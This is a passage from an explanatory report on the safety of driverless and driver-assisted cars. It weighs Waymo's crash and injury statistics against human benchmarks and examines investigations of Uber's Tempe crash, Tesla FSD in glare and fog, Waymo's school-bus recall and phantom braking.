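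Perception errors don't appear in crash statistics if the tracker, another sensor or a low speed prevents a crash. Detailed maps tell the car where to expect lanes and traffic lights, and the car can ask a remote worker for help when it meets something confusing. A car with mediocre perception and a cautious planner could have the same crash rate as one with excellent perception and a less cautious planner.

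If missed objects caused all three serious crashes, the fleet would have made one severe miss every 900,000 hours under the model by Oboril and colleagues, in which about one such miss in five leads to a collision. Popov and colleagues assumed that as few as one in 10,000 hazards recognised late leads to an accident, which would mean the cars overlooked a hazard every 450 hours. The same crash record therefore fits miss rates that differ by a factor of 2,000. It is also possible that perception caused none of the three crashes.

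### What can be said about deaths

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles in recent years. At that rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in three or four deaths.

A local figure makes a better comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in four of Waymo's areas, again without freeways. At that rate, human-driven cars would be involved in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo's cars have driven.

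*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by the time they had driven 127 million miles. The company was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that this death rate was higher than that of American drivers, who average about one death per 80 million miles.

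That comparison mixes units because it divides Waymo's miles by crashes that involved its cars, which gives 64 million, but divides the nation's miles by deaths. When both rates count vehicles involved in fatal crashes, the local human rate is one per 45 million miles, so Waymo looks somewhat better instead of worse. But two crashes are too few for either comparison to mean much.

The longer record doesn't settle the matter either. If the total were still two fatal crashes at 271.3 million miles, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. If the total were three, the chance of three or fewer would be 15%. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

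Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison of death rates will take about two billion miles of driving. At four million miles a week, Waymo would need another eight years, or less if its fleet keeps growing. The evidence on serious injuries makes it likely that deaths are lower too, but it does not measure deaths directly.

### Independent and insurance analyses

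Instead of using Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The driverless rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

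The study also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymo's cars were themselves rear-ended 40% less often, although that difference was not statistically significant.

San Francisco is where the two analyses disagree. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there, 90%, while Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds, their smallest reduction apart from Austin, where there was little data. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be responsible. The benchmarks themselves also differ:

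| Human injury crashes per million miles | IIHS | Waymo, before the 32% correction |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 4.56 |

The IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, where Waymo was not driving at the time, while Waymo's method gives most weight to the dense streets its cars use. Waymo's method fits its driving better, but its benchmark is more than three times as high as the IIHS rate and deserves an independent check. Using the IIHS rate for San Francisco, with the same correction for unreported crashes, would lower Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 71%.

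*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared only the types of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data, so it could include every US operator that reports to NHTSA. In more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were the striking vehicle about one eighth as often as they were the struck one, while human drivers are in each role equally often. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across another vehicle's path also made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. These results cannot show whether driverless cars crash less, but they agree with the pattern in Waymo's figures.

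Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police records. Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population, according to the summary of the results in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of the newest cars. Liability claims come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do, because people usually claim against the party they blame.

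### Criticisms and Waymo's replies

Waymo's own staff produced much of the published analysis. Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that outsiders lack the raw data. Waymo replied that anyone can download its crash lists and mileage by location, and that its methods have passed peer review. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly addresses Liu's objection, but it relies on Waymo's mileage and crash reports, and two of its three authors had earlier worked with Waymo researchers to write guidelines for such comparisons.

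Company-written crash reports can also be misleading. Jang used a language model to identify from the descriptions which vehicle struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them.

Another concern is Waymo's limited area of operation. Quartz reports that analysts point to its reliance on city roads it has mapped in advance, and Liu notes that most of these roads have speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Waymo answers that its benchmark comes from the same places and kinds of road. That makes the comparison fairer, but the figures hardly cover motorways or snow. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do more of their driving then than human drivers do, the comparison understates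 their advantage.

Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). An empty car has nobody inside to injure, and Jang calculates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes of driverless and human-driven cars cause an injury. Waymo points out that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. The 82% reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag is therefore good evidence that empty seats do not explain most of the result.

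Koopman also argues that a company should "reset the odometer" after each major software update, since the new version might be worse. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions and says that dividing them would weaken the statistics. But testing each version separately is feasible for serious injuries. By the 3/T rule, a new version would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it beats the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. The fleet drives that far in less than four weeks. The same test for fatal crashes would take about eight months.

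### What other operators publish

No other US operator releases enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Zoox reported five injury crashes between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, some with a test driver on board. Tesla reported two in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March, but it withholds descriptions of its crashes, so outsiders cannot tell what happened.

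A fleet may have no injury crashes on record simply because it is small. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, where Tesla runs its robotaxis, a company would need to drive about 900,000 miles without an injury crash before it could claim to be safer than human drivers.

In China, Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. That is enough for a meaningful comparison, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, also told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about robotaxi problems.

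Even the US reports are hard to compare. Waymo lists the operator of a driverless car as "none", whereas Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that closed in 2024, listed a remote operator. Jang found that a researcher who selects only reports marked "none" gets 455 crashes from Waymo and only one from another company.

### Supervised miles and disengagements

Tesla's billions of miles with driver assistance cannot fill this gap, because a driver is there to correct the system's mistakes. Suppose a system would crash once every 10,000 miles on its own, and its driver prevents 99 of every 100 crashes. The recorded rate would be one crash per million miles, which measures the system and driver together. Drivers also choose where to switch the system on, so the roads may be easier than average.

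In early tests in California between 2015 and 2019, Waymo had 15 crashes per million miles and Cruise had 67, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), while the national rate for passenger cars was about 4.4. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, which raised their rates, but test drivers' interventions lowered them. The paper warns that these rates do not reflect the true safety of the driving systems.

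A *disengagement* occurs when a test driver takes over or the system hands back control. Disengagement counts include mistakes that the driver caught, but they also depend on how nervous the drivers are, what instructions they have and how difficult the routes are. A company could halve its disengagements by telling drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which would make the tests more dangerous without changing the software.

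## What crash and defect investigations show

Crash totals show little about what a car's driving software did. Investigators can sometimes obtain the vehicle's logs and reconstruct what its perception system output and how the planner responded. They can then tell whether the software missed an object, misclassified it, misjudged its position, or perceived it correctly but planned a bad response.

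Two US agencies conduct most of these investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual crashes, determines a probable cause and recommends changes. NHTSA looks for defects that affect a whole model or fleet. It begins with a preliminary evaluation, which it may upgrade to an engineering analysis, and the case can end in a safety recall. For a self-driving car, a safety recall (unrelated to the detection score called recall) often means a software update.

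### The Tempe crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour, with one operator behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

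| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
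| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system tracked the woman from the first detection until the crash, but never labelled her as a pedestrian. A benchmark that scores each class separately would have recorded a missed pedestrian throughout, while a test that scored only whether the system detected something at her position would have recorded few or no misses.

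The wrong labels mattered because the system used them to predict where an object was going. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. It could use measured speed to predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross, but only if it kept the label "pedestrian" from one moment to the next.

Each change of label also made the system ignore the woman's earlier positions. Without them it could not calculate her speed, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the system predicted that she would travel along the next lane like a car or a cyclist. Keeping her history might therefore not have been enough, since the system would still have used the wrong label to predict where she was going.

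Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its increase to 5 metres per second squared each second. Based on the recorded speeds, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop within those limits. It was still about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the system mistook the woman for a cyclist in the next lane. A correct prediction at that moment could have prevented the crash without emergency braking.

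The unstable labels were a warning. In the motorway simulations described earlier, slowing down whenever detections became unstable cut the collision rate by about two thirds. The labels in Uber's car kept changing for about four seconds, but the car did not slow down in response. It lost a little speed only because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction.

### The suppressed braking

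Uber's self-driving system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 8.4 metres per second squared, harder than Uber allowed. The system then held back its brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but did not alert her. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it feared false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

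After the delay, the car was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make an impact less severe. At 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. It hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

This was a wrong decision about a hazard that the car had finally recognised, but the earlier predictions mattered more. Even without the one-second delay, the impact speed would have been roughly 31 to 35 miles an hour, because Uber limited how quickly braking could build up. By then, only braking beyond the system's limits could have stopped the car in time.

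The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake might have done better. In Volvo's simulations, it started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, this slowed the car enough for her to get out of its path. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the real result could have been worse. The factory system was off during automated driving, so it could not help when Uber's system failed. It was off because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands.

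The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by a television show streaming on her phone, rather than any of these faults. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. The NTSB listed the perception errors in its findings as a limitation whose risk Uber had not adequately managed.

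Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to consider that a pedestrian may cross anywhere. It also removed the delay and let braking build up four times as fast. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. The company reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45.

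### Vehicles missed in glare, fog and dust

In the Tempe crash, the sensors detected the pedestrian, but the software misinterpreted their data. NHTSA's largest current case about perception concerns conditions in which cameras may not capture a clear image of an object.

One NHTSA investigation involves FSD, Tesla's driver-assistance software, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crash reports. In March 2026, it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis numbered EA26002 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026), which covers about 3.2 million cars. By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and was looking at six more recent incidents that might be related.

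The investigation focuses on a program that is meant to detect when poor visibility is impairing the cameras and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the program failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. NHTSA says that in each of those, FSD either lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

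The evidence for the additional crashes therefore suggests that the detector missed something and the warning then came late or not at all. If the warning program uses the same images as the detector, as seems likely in a system that relies only on cameras, the two failures share a cause. Glare that hides a vehicle can also hide the evidence that something is wrong. As with the three-sensor vote, multiplying the two failure rates would then greatly underestimate how often both fail.

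Tesla started work on an update to the warning program on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. It told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025 the company said publicly that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the updated warning program or which cars had it.

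On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further questions. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks for the alarm thresholds of the programs that detect poor visibility, and for their numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses.

One question is whether Tesla's changes to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility increased the number of misses. Raising the detection threshold would have done so, but a better detector could have reduced both kinds of error. The counts that NHTSA requested could show which of these happened.

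NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less noticeable alert could lead to more crashes even if the cameras and the detector stayed the same. In the letter, the agency also asked Tesla to confirm or correct public statements, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to watch closely in fog, when the system most needs supervision.

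### School buses and an incomplete fix

Waymo's school bus problem looks more like a wrong decision. US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a driverless Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The car passed the extended stop arm on one side of the bus and came near students getting off on the other.

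NHTSA reasoned that there had probably been earlier incidents, because Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week. A single reported failure in a fleet that size is unlikely to be the only one, because every car runs similar software and most encounters have no witness who files a report.

Waymo issued a recall on 10 December 2025. According to the company's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus could set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm.

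The cars began to respond correctly, so they had probably detected the bus and its signals at first. The planner may then have wrongly cleared them to proceed, or the perception system may have lost the flashing lights or the stop arm after a few seconds, which would be a late miss or a wrong label. The description of the defect fits both explanations. A test that checks only whether the car detects the bus on approach would miss both faults.

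Waymo said it had finished updating all affected cars by 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. The NTSB is investigating cases in Austin, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026, and has not yet determined a probable cause. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to find out whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete.

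This shows that the update did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced it. Suppose the records cover 12 weeks before the fix, when the fleet drove two million miles a week, and 30 weeks after it, at three million miles a week:

| Effect of the fix on incidents per mile | Share of incidents after the fix |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Halved | 65% |
| Cut by three quarters | 48% |

Most of the incidents could therefore have come after the fix even if it halved their rate. Publicity might also have led schools to report more of them. To measure the fix's effect, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period.

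The public cannot do even the simpler calculation, because the total number of incidents is hidden, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but this is weak evidence of improvement, since a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing one. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. If that is still true, these safety-relevant errors would not appear in the injury statistics from the previous section.

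The case also shows a limit of the fleet learning cycle. Waymo detected a failure, changed the software and updated every car within weeks, but a fast update helps only if the developer has identified the cause and tested the change on enough different encounters. Buses stop on different roads, with different traffic and children moving around them, so a fix based on the first few incidents may not work in later ones.

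### A child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, suffered minor injuries. NHTSA noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

The perception system may not have made an error. If the SUV completely hid the child, no camera or lidar on the car could have detected the child sooner. Alternatively, the car might have reacted late once the child came into view, or missed a part of the child that was already visible. NHTSA's description of the event does not establish which of these happened.

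Speed matters more than detection in such a case. Suppose, for illustration, that a child appears 10 metres ahead of a car with a perfect detector. The car takes 0.3 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 15 miles an hour, it stops after about 5 metres. From 25 miles an hour, it needs about 12 metres to stop, so it hits the child at about 13 miles an hour.

The investigation therefore has to consider whether the car should have been driving more slowly. The visible children, the crossing guard and the parked vehicles were reasons for caution before the child appeared. If the car detected them and still drove too fast, it perceived them correctly but chose the wrong speed. If it was already driving as slowly as a careful person would, it may not have made an error.

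Waymo's June 2026 recall over construction zones raises a similar difficulty. A car that enters a closed lane may have missed the cones, placed them in the wrong lane, or detected everything correctly and planned a path between them. These errors would look the same to a witness, but each would need a different remedy.

### Harm from false braking

The largest investigation of false braking found very little harm. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year inquiry into "phantom braking" that covered 695,000 Teslas from the 2021 and 2022 model years. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 25,900 incidents and identified no collisions.

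In a typical complaint, a car travelling at motorway speed lost 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds, with nothing ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, which suggests the system sometimes mistook a shadow for an obstacle. NHTSA did not analyse individual images in its summary, so wrong measurements or wrong decisions may also have contributed to the braking.

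The slowdowns were short and usually left the following driver time to react. If a car loses 20 miles an hour in one second, a vehicle following 20 metres behind at a constant speed takes about 2.7 seconds to reach it. The Tesla drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. A driverless car has nobody to do that, so the same false alarm could last longer.

These figures allow a rough check of Popov and colleagues' assumption that at most one false alarm in 100,000 causes an accident. If the 25,900 incidents were a random sample, the lack of collisions among them would show, by the 3/T rule, that fewer than about one in 8,600 such incidents leads to a collision. That limit is compatible with the assumption but too loose to confirm it. The incidents are also not a random sample, and NHTSA cautioned that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

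The timing of false braking in Tesla's data partly matched the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. This counts against the argument that removing radar makes a car safer, but it does not prove that the switch caused the false braking. Tesla released two software updates in early 2022 that addressed the problem, and reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Drivers may also have become used to the false braking and stopped reporting it.

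A car that stops completely is much more dangerous than one that slows briefly, because traffic at 65 miles an hour approaches it at 29 metres a second. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* reports that both cars had stopped on freeways before the impacts. If a phantom object caused the stops, these may be the most serious known cases of harm from false braking. But a driver-assistance system can also stop a car because the driver has not responded to its warnings, or because of a fault unrelated to perception.

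Uber's earlier test record is just as hard to interpret. The NTSB lists 37 other crashes and incidents involving its test cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Needless braking by the test car may have caused some of these crashes, and inattentive drivers may have caused others. The NTSB does not give the causes, so the record cannot be used to estimate how often false alarms did harm.

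### Why case files do not give error rates

A single well-documented case can expose a fault that affects a whole fleet. Uber's other Volvos ran the same software as the car in Tempe, so they could also lose a pedestrian's tracking history when the software changed the pedestrian's label. Uber had not corrected the fault even though its fleet had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, with operators ready to intervene.

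Several cases together can point to a shared cause. Nine Tesla crashes in glare, fog or dust are good evidence that poor visibility can make both the detector and the driver warning fail. They cannot be used to estimate the share of Tesla crashes that happen in poor visibility, because NHTSA selected them for that condition. Every crash in the file would involve poor visibility even if poor visibility caused only one Tesla crash in a thousand.

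The number of cases also does not give a crash rate unless the distance driven is known. NHTSA's investigation of Avride, another company developing robotaxis, covers 16 crashes. That would be almost five times the national rate of 3.3 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles if the cars had driven one million miles, but about half the national rate if they had driven ten million. Even with a known mileage, the comparison would be fair only if both counts treated minor contacts the same way.

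A driver feels every instance of sudden braking and can report it, but usually never finds out that the system missed a vehicle if nothing happens. The misses recorded in the two Tesla investigations are therefore almost all ones that ended in a crash, while the false alarms include thousands that did no damage. So the counts, 25,900 incidents in one investigation and nine crashes in the other, do not show that false alarms are thousands of times more common than dangerous misses.

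Some crashes are missing from the files. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the regulator believes this may have led to under-reporting. Outsiders see even less because Tesla withholds its crash descriptions. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) is one attempt to piece together a record of the fatal crashes.

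How precisely investigators can identify an error depends on their access to the company's data. Uber gave the NTSB a full set of sensor data, so the agency could establish which label the system had assigned at each moment. The published summaries of the Tesla and Waymo cases contain no comparable data, so most of the classifications above remain provisional. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for counts of misses and false alarms. These would come closer to a real error rate than anything in the crash files, but Tesla can ask the regulator to keep them confidential.
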